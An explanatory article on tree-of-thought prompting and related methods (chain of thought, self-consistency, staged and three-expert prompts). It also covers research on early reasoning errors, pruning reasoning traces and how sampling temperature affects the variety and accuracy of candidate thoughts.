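# Tree-of-Thought Prompting: Sampling Candidate Thoughts Before Answering

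## What tree-of-thought prompting is

In tree-of-thought prompting, a large language model writes several short candidate thoughts, each a possible step or approach, and reasons over them before it answers. A thought may be a few words, an equation or a paragraph. The name dates from May 2023, and people now use it for anything from a program that calls a model dozens of times to a four-sentence request typed into a chat window, which behave quite differently.

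### Writing from left to right

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

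Each factor depends only on the tokens to its left. Once a token is written, it becomes part of the input for every later token, and the generation loop cannot delete it. *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) gives this lack of "backward editing" as one of two reasons why models fail at problems that need trial and error. The other is that ordinary generation has no step for checking the work.

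The Game of 24 shows how this can go wrong. A player gets four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, and must combine them by ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. One solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). If a model starts with 13 + 10 = 23, it has 4, 9 and 23 left. No arithmetic on those three numbers gives 24, so the model can't solve the puzzle unless it starts again.

A model can write "that does not work" and try something else further down the page. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before the answer, often do this, but ordinary generation does not require it. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which the steps after an early mistake are consistent with one another and reinforce the mistake. They add that the evidence concerns particular models, prompts and tasks, and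 does not prove a general inability to self-correct.

### One sum, answered three ways

Three simpler methods came before tree-of-thought prompting, and one arithmetic problem can illustrate them all. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? The problem comes from *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods. The replies below are invented.

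| Method | What the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 9 | 9 |
| Chain of thought | 23 − 20 = 3 apples left after lunch. 3 + 6 = 9. | 9 |
| Self-consistency, three samples | A: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. B: 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9. C: 23 + 6 = 29. | 9, by two votes to one |

In direct answering, which many papers call input-output (IO) prompting, the model gives its answer without writing down any steps. Getting from 23, 20 and 6 to 9 this way is easy, but direct answering becomes difficult when a question takes many steps.

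In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes a thought z₁, then z₂ with z₁ in view, and continues until it writes an answer that depends on the question and all the thoughts before it. Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 by putting a worked example in the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, credits Kojima and colleagues with the simplest version, which uses no example and just adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step." In practice, the model writes the chain as one continuous text, with no clear boundaries between thoughts.

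Self-consistency runs the chain several times from the same prompt and returns the most frequent answer. It works because sampling is random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning. Chain C left out lunch, but the other two chains gave the same answer, so the method returned that one. However, the model never compares alternative steps inside a chain, and voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it works for sums but not for essays.

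### Two papers in one week, and an idea from the 1950s

The idea of solving a problem by searching a tree is much older than language models. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who worked on general problem-solving programs in the 1950s, described a problem solver as moving through a space of partial solutions. Each point in the tree is a partial solution, each branch is an operation that changes it, and rules of thumb guide the choice of branch. Two papers posted two days apart in mid-May 2023 applied this idea to language models.

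Long, of Theta Labs, built a solver for small Sudoku puzzles by combining a language model with ordinary software. A prompter shows the model the board and asks for only the next step. A checker tests the returned board against the rules of Sudoku. A memory module stores the conversation and every partial board, and a controller uses that record to direct the search. In Long's sample puzzle, the top row of a 4×4 board reads 3, blank, blank, 2. If the model puts a 1 in the second cell, it clashes with a 1 lower in the same column, so the checker rejects the board and the controller returns to the previous one. The controller also abandons a legal board after trying more than five continuations without success, and the run ends after at most 100 rounds of conversation.

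In this design the model only has to make good guesses, because the code catches the illegal ones. Long also sketched a controller that would use reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, to learn when to backtrack. The Prompt Engineering Guide's online page *Tree of Thoughts (ToT)* treats that controller as the main difference from the other May paper, but the solver Long tested used the two fixed rules just described.

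The Sudoku paper also contains a theoretical argument. The number of computing steps behind a single reply grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Generalised Sudoku is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no single reply can solve some puzzles, and a system that keeps calling the model can attempt more. Because the argument concerns boards of unlimited size, it does not explain why a model would fail on the boards Long used, which were three to five cells a side. For those, the lack of any way to check or undo steps seems the better explanation.

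The best-known form of the method comes from the second paper, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which drew on the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon. Each node of the tree holds the problem and the thoughts so far. From a node, the model proposes several next thoughts and evaluates how promising each one looks, instead of relying on a rule-based checker. The chess computer Deep Blue used heuristics that people had programmed, and the Go program AlphaGo used heuristics it had learned. Yao and colleagues proposed a third option, a model that reasons in plain language. Because the model does the evaluating, the method can also be applied to tasks without fixed rules, such as planning a passage of prose. However, its evaluations can be wrong, unlike those of a correctly coded Sudoku checker.

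### The simpler methods as small trees

Yao and colleagues describe direct answering, chain of thought and self-consistency as special cases of tree of thought in which the tree has limited depth and breadth. This is easy to see in the graph notation of Besta and colleagues, where each thought is a node and an edge connects it to each thought it depends on.

Drawn as a tree, direct answering has two nodes, the question and the answer, joined by one edge. Chain of thought is a single path, with no alternatives to choose between. Self-consistency has several paths that start from the same question and run separately until a vote at the end. In the full tree-of-thought method, any node can have several children, which are evaluated before an answer is reached.

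The apple problem illustrates that last difference. Samples B and C both began with 23 + 6 = 29, but B went on to subtract the apples used for lunch and C stopped. Self-consistency compares only the final answers, 9 and 29, so it does not detect that both chains began with the same correct step. A tree would keep 29 as a partial solution, alongside the 3 from sample A, and the judge would assess what remained to be done for each. For 29, only the subtraction remains. The apple problem is easy enough not to need a tree, but in the Game of 24, where most first moves look equally plausible, judging partial solutions after the first step can keep the whole attempt from failing.

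### Three methods under one name

The two May papers present the full search, which needs a program around the model that prompts it for possible next steps, scores them and moves through the tree. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls this program an "algorithmic wrapper". The need for such code is the main obstacle for many of those researchers.

A staged prompt has the model think before answering but leaves out the search, so the model never scores branches or backtracks. It handles one question in a short, fixed series of model calls. The first call asks for a few initial thoughts but no answer. A key-concept step then identifies the principles that matter, which for the apple problem would be little more than "start, minus use, plus purchases". The last call uses those concepts to answer the question.

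Similar sequences have been published. Yao and colleagues tried a short version of their own method in which the model samples five strategies, votes for the best, writes five solutions from it and votes again. This version also works in stages, but it selects one of the candidates, while the staged prompt condenses them. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tests a prompt that includes a concept step but uses only one call. It tells the model to clarify the question, identify the relevant concepts, propose an answer, criticise that answer and confirm it. A staged prompt is often not strictly a tree. When the key-concept step reads all the initial thoughts together, one node has several parents, and Besta and colleagues class that shape as a graph of thoughts.

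Most people meet tree-of-thought prompting as a single prompt. Within days of the two papers, Dave Hulbert, a software developer, noticed that both methods called a model repeatedly, usually from Python code, whereas chain of thought needed only a sentence. In *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (Hulbert, 2023), he proposed a prompt that begins "Imagine three different experts are answering this question." Each expert writes down one step and shares it with the group before they all go on to the next, and "If any expert realises they're wrong at any point then they leave."

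The result is closer to a chain of thought that describes a tree than to a tree search, because the model writes everything in one reply, from left to right. The experts are not independent samples, since the model can see the first expert's step when it writes the second's. If an expert leaves, their reasoning stays in the text and can still influence what follows.

The difference matters because sources may use the same name for either method. The review *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2025) distinguishes the framework from the single prompt, but some others do not. A prompt guide from NIOO-KNAW, the Netherlands Institute of Ecology, quotes the success rates that Yao and colleagues obtained with the full search, then gives readers Hulbert's prompt as the "most tested version". In *Structured Reasoning with Tree-of-Thoughts for Bengali Math Word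 Problems* (2025), the method is a system instruction, which is text the model receives before each question. A reported score for "tree of thought" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

### Testing the three experts

Hulbert's own evidence was one worked example and no benchmark. In the example, Bob puts a ball in a cup, carries the cup to the bedroom, turns it upside down and then takes it to the garden, and the model has to say where the ball is. ChatGPT 3.5 answered "the garden" when asked directly, and again when told to think carefully and explain. With the three-expert prompt it correctly answered "the bedroom". In the printed reply, the experts admit their mistakes but none of them leaves, so the rule about leaving, the only one that resembles pruning a tree, played no part in the success. Hulbert wrote that the approach had not been tested extensively.

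Borges and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, later ran controlled tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from 50 of its courses, using eight prompting strategies. One was a longer variant of Hulbert's prompt, in which the imagined experts criticise each other, backtrack to the point of an error and continue until they agree. On English multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 got 63.2% right with this prompt, 51.8% when answering directly and 64.4% with a plain request for step-by-step reasoning, each plus or minus 1.7 points. The plain request did just as well as the expert prompt, so there is no sign that the imagined discussion added anything to the reasoning. On open questions in English, which GPT-4 also graded, the expert prompt scored 61.8%, about the same as direct answering at 62.4% and below the step-by-step request at 67.4%.

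Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, tested the idea on three small models that judged from a transcript whether a speaker was cognitively impaired. Compared with direct classification, the three-expert prompt improved results for the two larger models and worsened them for the smallest. Giving the experts relevant professions, such as speech-language pathologist, worked better than leaving them anonymous in all three models, though the smallest still did better with direct classification. The test set held only 71 people, so a few changed classifications could noticeably shift the scores.

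Versions of tree-of-thought prompting use different combinations of four operations. The model generates candidate thoughts, a key-concept step condenses them, an evaluator judges them, and a search procedure picks which to extend. The sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, helps determine how much the candidate thoughts vary. The full search does not need the condensing step, the staged prompt usually omits judging and searching, and Hulbert's prompt has the model generate, judge and search in a single reply.

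## Generating the candidate thoughts

The evaluator can only choose among the candidates the generator produces, so if none of the first candidates can lead to a solution, the search fails however carefully the model judges them. Extra samples help most at the start, because every later step builds on any mistake made there.

### Why early thoughts deserve extra samples

Yao and colleagues measured how soon GPT-4 went wrong in the Game of 24. After each step of a chain of thought, they checked whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. About 60% of the chains had failed after the first step, which can be as short as "4 + 9".

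Sampling several first steps is a remedy that takes little compute. If every puzzle had the same 60% failure rate, five independent first steps would all fail with probability 0.6⁵, about 8%, so at least one would succeed in 92% of puzzles. The true figure is below 92% because puzzles differ in difficulty, and a model that starts badly on a hard puzzle tends to do so every time.

Unlike those chains, which had a fixed three-step format, reasoning models can start again, and often do. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this ability helps two small open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, recover from a bad start. They took 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For each question, they sampled 64 traces, or full runs of written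 reasoning, from each model.

The test needs a rule for where the first step ends. Reasoning models often begin a new approach with the word "Alternatively", so Liao and colleagues counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. They didn't use "Wait" because it was too common and too ambiguous. These first steps are long, averaging 1,355 tokens, or roughly a thousand words, in a set of 53 that they also published.

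They stopped the reasoning after the first step, made the model answer, and counted the step as correct if the answer was right. They compared this result with the answer the same trace reached when run to its end. They excluded questions on which all 64 traces succeeded or all 64 failed, which left 38 questions for the DeepSeek model. Traces with an incorrect first step reached the right answer 40 percentage points less often than traces with a correct one. The gap was 43 points on the hardest questions and 33 on the easiest. The correlation between a correct first step and a correct final answer was 0.60. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

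A first step that contains no mistake is also labeled "incorrect" if it stops halfway through the work, because the model can't answer yet. Part of the 40 points may therefore reflect how far a trace had got rather than an error the model failed to repair.

Another experiment by Liao and colleagues avoids this problem by planting an error. They took the closing summary of a trace that had ended correctly, deleted the sentences that announce the answer, and gave the rest to the model as its own first step. In the altered version, they also changed the correct answer by 1 or by 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. In their printed example, a geometry solution correctly finds m = 100 and n = 13, but the altered text gives m + n as 103 instead of 113. In both versions, the model continued after the word "Alternatively".

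| Model | Final accuracy, correct first step | Final accuracy, altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

In the geometry example, a model could have recovered by redoing one addition. The models usually did not recover, even though Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens per question. This is good evidence that these models rely on numbers already in their own reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the beginning of a trace in particular, because the planted error comes at the end of an otherwise complete solution and no matching test put an error in the middle of a trace.

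The 53 published first steps form a benchmark called LaBoR, which comes closer to a naturally bad start. Each contest question is paired with a flawed opening that the DeepSeek model wrote and from which neither that model nor a 14B sibling recovered. Liao and colleagues ran eight open models on the questions with and without the flawed opening. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, or two to six of the 53 answers. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% and lost nothing. The drops are much smaller than 40 points, partly because the questions were so hard that the models had less accuracy to lose. The results still suggest that a strong enough model can recover from a bad opening.

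*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) looks directly for mistakes in the reasoning of a 1.5B version of the DeepSeek model on questions from AIME and the easier AMC contests. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked every paragraph of the reasoning and marked it invalid if it introduced an error that blocked the right answer. People verified these judgements. Errors often appeared early, and later paragraphs followed sensibly from them. But the model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the same intermediate point, and in those cases several samples are better than one.

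### How large a thought should be

Yao and colleagues recommend making each thought small enough for the model to write several promising and different versions of it, and large enough for an evaluator to judge whether it leads toward a solution.

Making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 shows why a thought should be neither too small nor too large. After the single token "13", an evaluator can't judge progress, because any operation could come next. After "13 − 9 = 4", the numbers left are 4, 4 and 10, and the evaluator can look for a way to finish, such as (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. A complete solution is even easier to check, but by then the model has made all its choices. Sampling whole solutions and picking among them is a good method, but it can't abandon a bad beginning early or build on a good one.

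One equation per thought also keeps the search small. For the Game of 24, *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts up to 48 possible moves for the first step, 24 for the second and 8 for the last, which multiply to 9,216 complete sequences. A search that listed every move but kept only the best five positions after each step would look at 48 + 5 × 24 + 5 × 8 = 208 partial solutions. These counts treat 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 as different moves, so the number of distinct moves is smaller.

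The right size for a thought depends on the task. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a word or two. For a four-paragraph passage they used a short plan, because it is hard to judge from one sentence how the whole passage would fit together. In a staged prompt for an ordinary question, a thought might be one approach described in a sentence or two. "Use conservation of energy" is specific enough to judge as right or wrong, unlike "think about the physics."

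### Independent samples or one list

Let x be the problem and z₁, …, zᵢ the thoughts chosen so far. There are two ways to get k candidates for the next thought. In independent sampling, the program sends the same prompt k times:

z⁽ʲ⁾ ~ p(zᵢ₊₁ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ), for j = 1, …, k

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". All k draws come from the same distribution, and no draw has any other candidate in view. In proposing, a single call asks for a list:

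[z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾] ~ p_propose(z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ)

Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of the list is a product. Writing s for the problem and the thoughts so far, it is:

p(z⁽¹⁾ | s) · p(z⁽²⁾ | s, z⁽¹⁾) · … · p(z⁽ᵏ⁾ | s, z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

Each proposal depends on the ones before it, so the model can avoid repeating itself. This dependence is a weakness in Hulbert's three-expert prompt, but it is useful here because the aim is to get different candidates rather than count votes.

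Yao and colleagues recommend independent sampling when thoughts are long and there are many possibilities, and proposing when thoughts are short and there are few. Independent samples of short thoughts are more likely to repeat. If a model gives a particular first move a probability of one half, that move will appear at least twice in five independent samples 81% of the time, and each repeat uses a call without adding an option. Two sampled paragraphs almost never match exactly because there are so many possible wordings, although they may still express the same idea. Raising the temperature also makes the samples more varied.

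In independent sampling, the programmer sets the number of candidates, k, whereas in proposing, the model can write a list of any length unless the prompt asks for a specific number. Asking a chatbot for three different approaches to a question is an example of proposing. Independent sampling would mean asking the same question in three new chats.

### The prompts in the 2023 code

Princeton NLP's *Official Repo of Tree of Thoughts (ToT)*, the code behind the original experiments, offers both methods as settings. It uses "sample" (independent sampling) for the creative-writing task and "propose" for the Game of 24. *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial that rebuilds the code, includes the prompts and GPT-4's responses.

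In the writing task, the model gets four unrelated sentences and must write a four-paragraph passage in which each paragraph ends with one of them. The prompt has these parts:

| Text of the prompt | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Write a coherent passage of 4 short paragraphs." | Sets the task |
| "The end sentence of each paragraph must be:" | Introduces the four given sentences |
| "Make a plan then write." | Asks for a thought before the passage |
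| "Your output should be of the following format:" | Introduces a template |
| "Plan: Your plan here. Passage: Your passage here." | Separates the plan from the passage |

The program creates the branches by sending this prompt five times. The prompt itself doesn't mention alternatives or trees. The program tells the model's interface to end each reply at the word "Passage:", so it gets five plans and no passages. After the evaluator picks a plan, the program appends it to the same prompt and samples five passages that follow it.

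In the tutorial's example, the sentences concern handstands, the smell of space, a woman who uses sign language to put off unwanted admirers, and how people perceive one another. Two of the five plans are nearly the same, though one is a numbered list and the other a paragraph. Both open in a gymnastics class where an instructor teaches a handstand, move to someone's first time in space, introduce a woman with an unusual way of avoiding attention, and end with a reflection on perception. Two more plans share the idea of a character who dreams of becoming an astronaut. So the five samples contain about three different ideas, and a check for identical text would not have detected the overlap.

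The Game of 24 prompt consists of one worked example and a new input, with no instructions. The example starts with the line "Input: 2 8 8 14" and the heading "Possible next steps:", followed by eight moves, each with the numbers that remain, as in "14 - 8 = 6 (left: 2 6 8)". The prompt ends with a new "Input:" line containing the current numbers and the same heading, and the model continues the pattern. The target of 24 does not appear in the prompt, so the model only lists legal moves, and a separate prompt is used to judge them. After each step, the program puts the remaining numbers into the input line and sends the prompt again.

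GPT-4 gave seven proposals for the input 1, 1, 1 and 8, which has the solution (1 + 1 + 1) × 8.

| GPT-4's proposal | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1, 2, 8 | Yes: (1 + 2) × 8 |
| 1 × 1 = 1 | 1, 1, 8 | No |
| 8 / 1 = 8 | 1, 1, 8 | No |
| 8 − 1 = 7 | 1, 1, 7 | No |
| 8 × 1 = 8 | 1, 1, 8 | No |
| 1 × 8 = 8 | 1, 1, 8 | No |
| 8 + 1 = 9 | 1, 1, 9 | No |

Seeing its earlier proposals kept the model from repeating a line word for word, but four of the seven leave the same numbers, and 8 × 1 and 1 × 8 are the same move. A program can find these repeats by comparing the remaining numbers, without another model call, but it can't easily find repeats among the gymnastics plans.

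### Invalid steps and copied examples

Chen and colleagues classify a candidate step as valid if it obeys the rules of the task, and as viable if it is valid and can still lead to a solution. In the table above, all seven proposals are valid, but only 1 + 1 = 2 is viable.

The tutorial also prints GPT-4's single chain of thought on the same four numbers, which fails both tests. The first step, 1 + 1 = 2, was good. The second multiplied 2 by 8, which was valid but not viable, because the remaining 1 and 16 can't make 24. The last step, 16 + 8 = 24, was invalid because the 8 had already been used. The final line was also wrong, because its expression equals 17. A generator that only proposes the next move is less likely to reuse a number, because the current numbers appear directly above where it writes.

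Weaker models make invalid steps far more often. When Chen and colleagues tried the original method with open models, some of the small ones had trouble producing legal moves at all. The researchers made the prompt more explicit by giving three examples, with four, three and two numbers, instead of one example with four, and by adding an instruction that each move must leave one number fewer. They also added code to filter out invalid steps, such as those where the remaining numbers don't match the move. The filter reduced the number of evaluations and somewhat improved the success rate.

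Examples in a prompt can cause a different failure. After three calculations, the model has to combine them into one equation, and the prompt shows it five finished examples. The smaller models often repeated one of those examples instead of using their own three steps. The copied equation can look right because its arithmetic is correct and the result is 24, but it uses the numbers from another puzzle. Checking that every input number appears exactly once will catch this. Open-ended questions rarely allow such a check, so when prompting for initial thoughts, it is safer to use examples cautiously or take them from a clearly different subject, where copying is easy to spot.

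### Measuring the quality of candidates

To compare generators without the influence of the evaluator, Chen and colleagues measured the share of candidates that are both distinct and viable:

generation quality = distinct viable candidates ÷ all candidates

For the seven proposals above, this is 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%. Deciding which steps are viable requires knowing every solution, so the researchers wrote a program that finds them all. They also paired each generator with a perfect artificial evaluator, so that every step started from a solvable position and an early mistake could not lower the scores of later steps.

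One study tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 27 billion. In the Game of 24, the quality of their candidate thoughts stayed below 25% for the first two steps, where there are many moves and few of them help. At the third step only two numbers remain, and even the 8B model scored above 78%. Quality fell below 25% again when the models had to merge the three calculations. The smaller models copied the examples at this step, and the 70B model did much better than the others.

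The early scores are consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding about the first step. They also mean that a generator will usually give the evaluator more bad candidates than good ones at the point where a wrong choice does the most harm.

The measure has a weakness that shows up in the study's other puzzle, Knights and Knaves, where each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out who is which. The generator made two candidates for each of three characters. A generator that always offered both possibilities would score exactly 50% and always include the right one. To score higher, it has to give the right identity twice for some characters, which reduces variety. The 8B model scored just over 50%, close to random guessing, and the larger models scored higher because they could more often identify the characters correctly.

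The share of viable candidates also ignores the length of the list. One viable move out of two gives 50% and four out of twenty give 20%, but the longer list offers four ways to succeed. Which list is better depends on the evaluator, since a reliable one will find the four good moves and a poor one has sixteen chances to choose wrongly. For a tree search, it helps to report both the share and how often at least one viable candidate appears.

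### Continuing only the best first steps

If the first step predicts the final answer, a program can evaluate that step before generating the rest. Liao and colleagues built a method on this idea for reasoning models, whose full traces are long and take a lot of compute to generate. They aim to match self-consistency with 64 complete traces while using less compute.

Their version starts 64 traces and stops each one after 512 tokens. The fixed length replaces the "Alternatively" rule because that word may come late or never, which would make the amount of compute unpredictable. A separate reward model, trained to rate the steps of mathematical solutions, then scores each opening. Scoring an opening takes about as much compute as generating one token. The program continues only the 16 highest-scoring openings and takes a majority vote among their final answers.

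Four reasoning models were tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a Harvard-MIT mathematics contest (HMMT) and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average accuracy over these four sets.

| Model | Vote of all 64 traces | Vote of the best 16 | Tokens used, compared with 64 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2% | 41.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2% | 70.1% | 29% |
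| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 68.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | 57.6% | 57.9% | 29% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and token use fell by about 70%. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5B model used 781,000 tokens per question for 64 full traces. Completing only 16 of them would use about a quarter of that, or 195,000 tokens. The 48 abandoned openings add 48 × 512, or nearly 25,000, which gives the reported total of 220,000.

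Sampling any 16 traces would save slightly more, since no openings would be abandoned. Selection is therefore worthwhile only if it beats 16 traces taken at random. A comparison with the full 64 can't show this alone, because a majority vote may gain little from its later samples. There is some evidence that selection helps. With the 32B model on the three mathematics contests, openings longer than 512 tokens gave consistently better results than ordinary sampling. Openings of 256 tokens did worse, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge. The lower limit on thought size therefore also applies when thoughts are hundreds of tokens long.

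The small differences in the table are also weak evidence. Each contest has 30 questions, so Qwen3-8B's rise from 56.7% to 60.0% on the HMMT questions comes from one extra correct answer.

The method also depends on having a good scorer. Swapping the 7B reward model for two 72B ones made little difference, but all three specialise in mathematics. On the science questions of GPQA, pruning lowered the 1.5B model's score by two points and the 32B model's by half a point, but raised the other two models' scores by one or two points. Liao and colleagues warn that the pruning method and the importance of the first step may not carry over to writing code, commonsense reasoning or creative writing.

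## Temperature and the variety of early thoughts

Extra first steps help a search only if they differ from one another. A program that samples its candidates independently usually raises the sampling temperature to make them differ. This adds less variety than people often expect, and it also makes errors more likely.

### What temperature does to a single choice

Before the model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature enters as a divisor, as *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out:

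pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Sampling at any other temperature raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum.

In the earlier puzzle with 1, 1, 1 and 8, the only useful first move is 1 + 1 = 2. As an invented example, a generator might assign probabilities of 0.70 to 8 − 1 = 7, 0.20 to 8 + 1 = 9 and 0.10 to 1 + 1 = 2. Temperature 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their total of 0.54 gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. Temperature 1.5 instead raises each probability to the power 2/3, which brings the three closer together.

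| Temperature | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Five samples are all the same | Five samples include 1 + 1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 62% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 17% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 0.586 | 0.254 | 0.160 | 7% | 58% |

The last column gives the chance that the search has anything useful to work with, which rises more than sixfold from the lowest temperature to the highest. The formula keeps the moves in the same order of likelihood at every temperature. As T approaches 0, the sampler picks the most likely move every time, which is known as greedy decoding.

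If the good move had been the most likely one, a single sample would find it 91% of the time at temperature 0.5 but only 59% of the time at 1.5. Five samples would include it at least 98% of the time at all three temperatures. So a search that draws several candidates and can recognise a good one can tolerate a higher temperature than a system that gives one answer.

### From one token to a whole thought

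The example treats a thought as one choice, but a real thought contains many tokens, and the sampler applies the temperature to each of them. Some of the extra randomness therefore changes only the wording. A higher temperature can produce both "Add two of the ones" and "1 + 1 = 2", which express the same idea, without ever producing a different move.

Errors can also enter at any token. If a higher temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being harmful, a 20-token thought has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful token, and a 100-token solution has a 63% chance. The real risk varies a great deal from token to token, but longer text has more chances for error, so short thoughts tolerate a high temperature better than long solutions do.

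In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) looked for the tokens where sampling causes errors. In one of their examples, a model adds up the price of a football kit and writes "So the cleats cost". The most likely next token is 20, which leads to the correct total of 115. If the sampler picks 30 instead, the model continues "30 - 20 = 10" and ends with 105.

They measured this danger as sampling risk. At a given point in the text, this is the model's accuracy if it continues greedily, minus its average accuracy if it samples only the next token and then continues greedily. In 100 correct solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they checked the points where the most likely next token was a whole number, and some of these points had a high sampling risk.

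Their method, selective sampling, uses a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether sampling the next token is risky. If it is, the program takes the most likely token, and otherwise it samples at a high temperature. To train the classifier, the researchers took the model's correct solutions, tried several alternative tokens at each point, and recorded which ones led to a wrong answer.

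On three sets of school mathematics problems, selective sampling gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than ordinary sampling with a cutoff for unlikely tokens. The two methods performed similarly at temperatures up to 0.5, and selective sampling did better above that. The classifier chose the most likely token more often at higher temperatures and on harder problems.

This is good evidence that a few tokens cause much of the lost accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the variety of ideas, because Troshin and colleagues counted distinct word sequences in the correct solutions, so two solutions with the same plan in different words would count as varied. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, so it suits people who run a model themselves.

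A simpler protection is to discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the highest one. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) sets the cutoff by adding up the squares of all the probabilities. In the paper's tests on mathematics and reasoning questions at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, this cutoff kept accuracy much steadier than the other rules did.

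Cutoffs can also remove the rare good idea. If the three moves above were single tokens at temperature 1, top-p at 0.95 would keep all three, and so would min-p with a fraction of 0.1. The cutoff of Tan and colleagues would be 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, which would leave only the move 8 − 1 = 7. At temperature 1.5 the cutoff would fall to 0.43, but the sampler would still pick that hopeless move every time.

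A temperature that works for one model can work badly for another. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), raising the temperature by 0.5 did no harm to Qwen3-1.7B, but the share of valid answers fell by 91 points for gpt-oss-20b and by 87 for OLMo. The test covered only some of the problems, but the differences are large enough to justify testing a temperature on each model before using it.

### How temperature affects repeated attempts

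The standard measure for repeated sampling is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts is correct. If P(T) is the chance that one attempt at temperature T succeeds, and the attempts use temperatures T₁ to T_K, then:

pass@K = 1 − (1 − P(T₁)) · (1 − P(T₂)) · … · (1 − P(T_K))

If all K samples use the same temperature T, this becomes 1 − (1 − P(T))ᴷ. The 41% in the table above is pass@5 when each sample has a 0.10 chance of success.

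In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how P(T) changes with temperature for individual questions. They used four models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B) and three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench for programming, MATH-500 for mathematics, and Hi-ToM, which asks what one character believes about another's beliefs. For each model and question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

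For nearly every question, the model's chance of success had a single peak as temperature varied. At temperature 0 the model always gives the same answer, so its chance of success is either 1 or 0. A curve that starts at 1 falls as temperature increases, while one that starts at 0 rises to a peak and then falls, because the output becomes close to random at very high temperatures. Many easy questions peak at a temperature just above 0, because the model's default answer is wrong and a little randomness is enough to move it to the right one.

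To compare questions, Orly and colleagues defined hardness as the number of attempts needed for about a 63% chance of success:

H = −1 ÷ ln(1 − P)

A question that the model solves 10% of the time at its best temperature has a hardness of about 9.5, and one that it solves 1% of the time has a hardness of about 100. The average best temperature changes with hardness. Harder questions also have a narrower range of temperatures that reach at least half the peak success rate, and they are less likely to share such a temperature with one another. Both the range and the overlap shrink gradually, with the logarithm of hardness.

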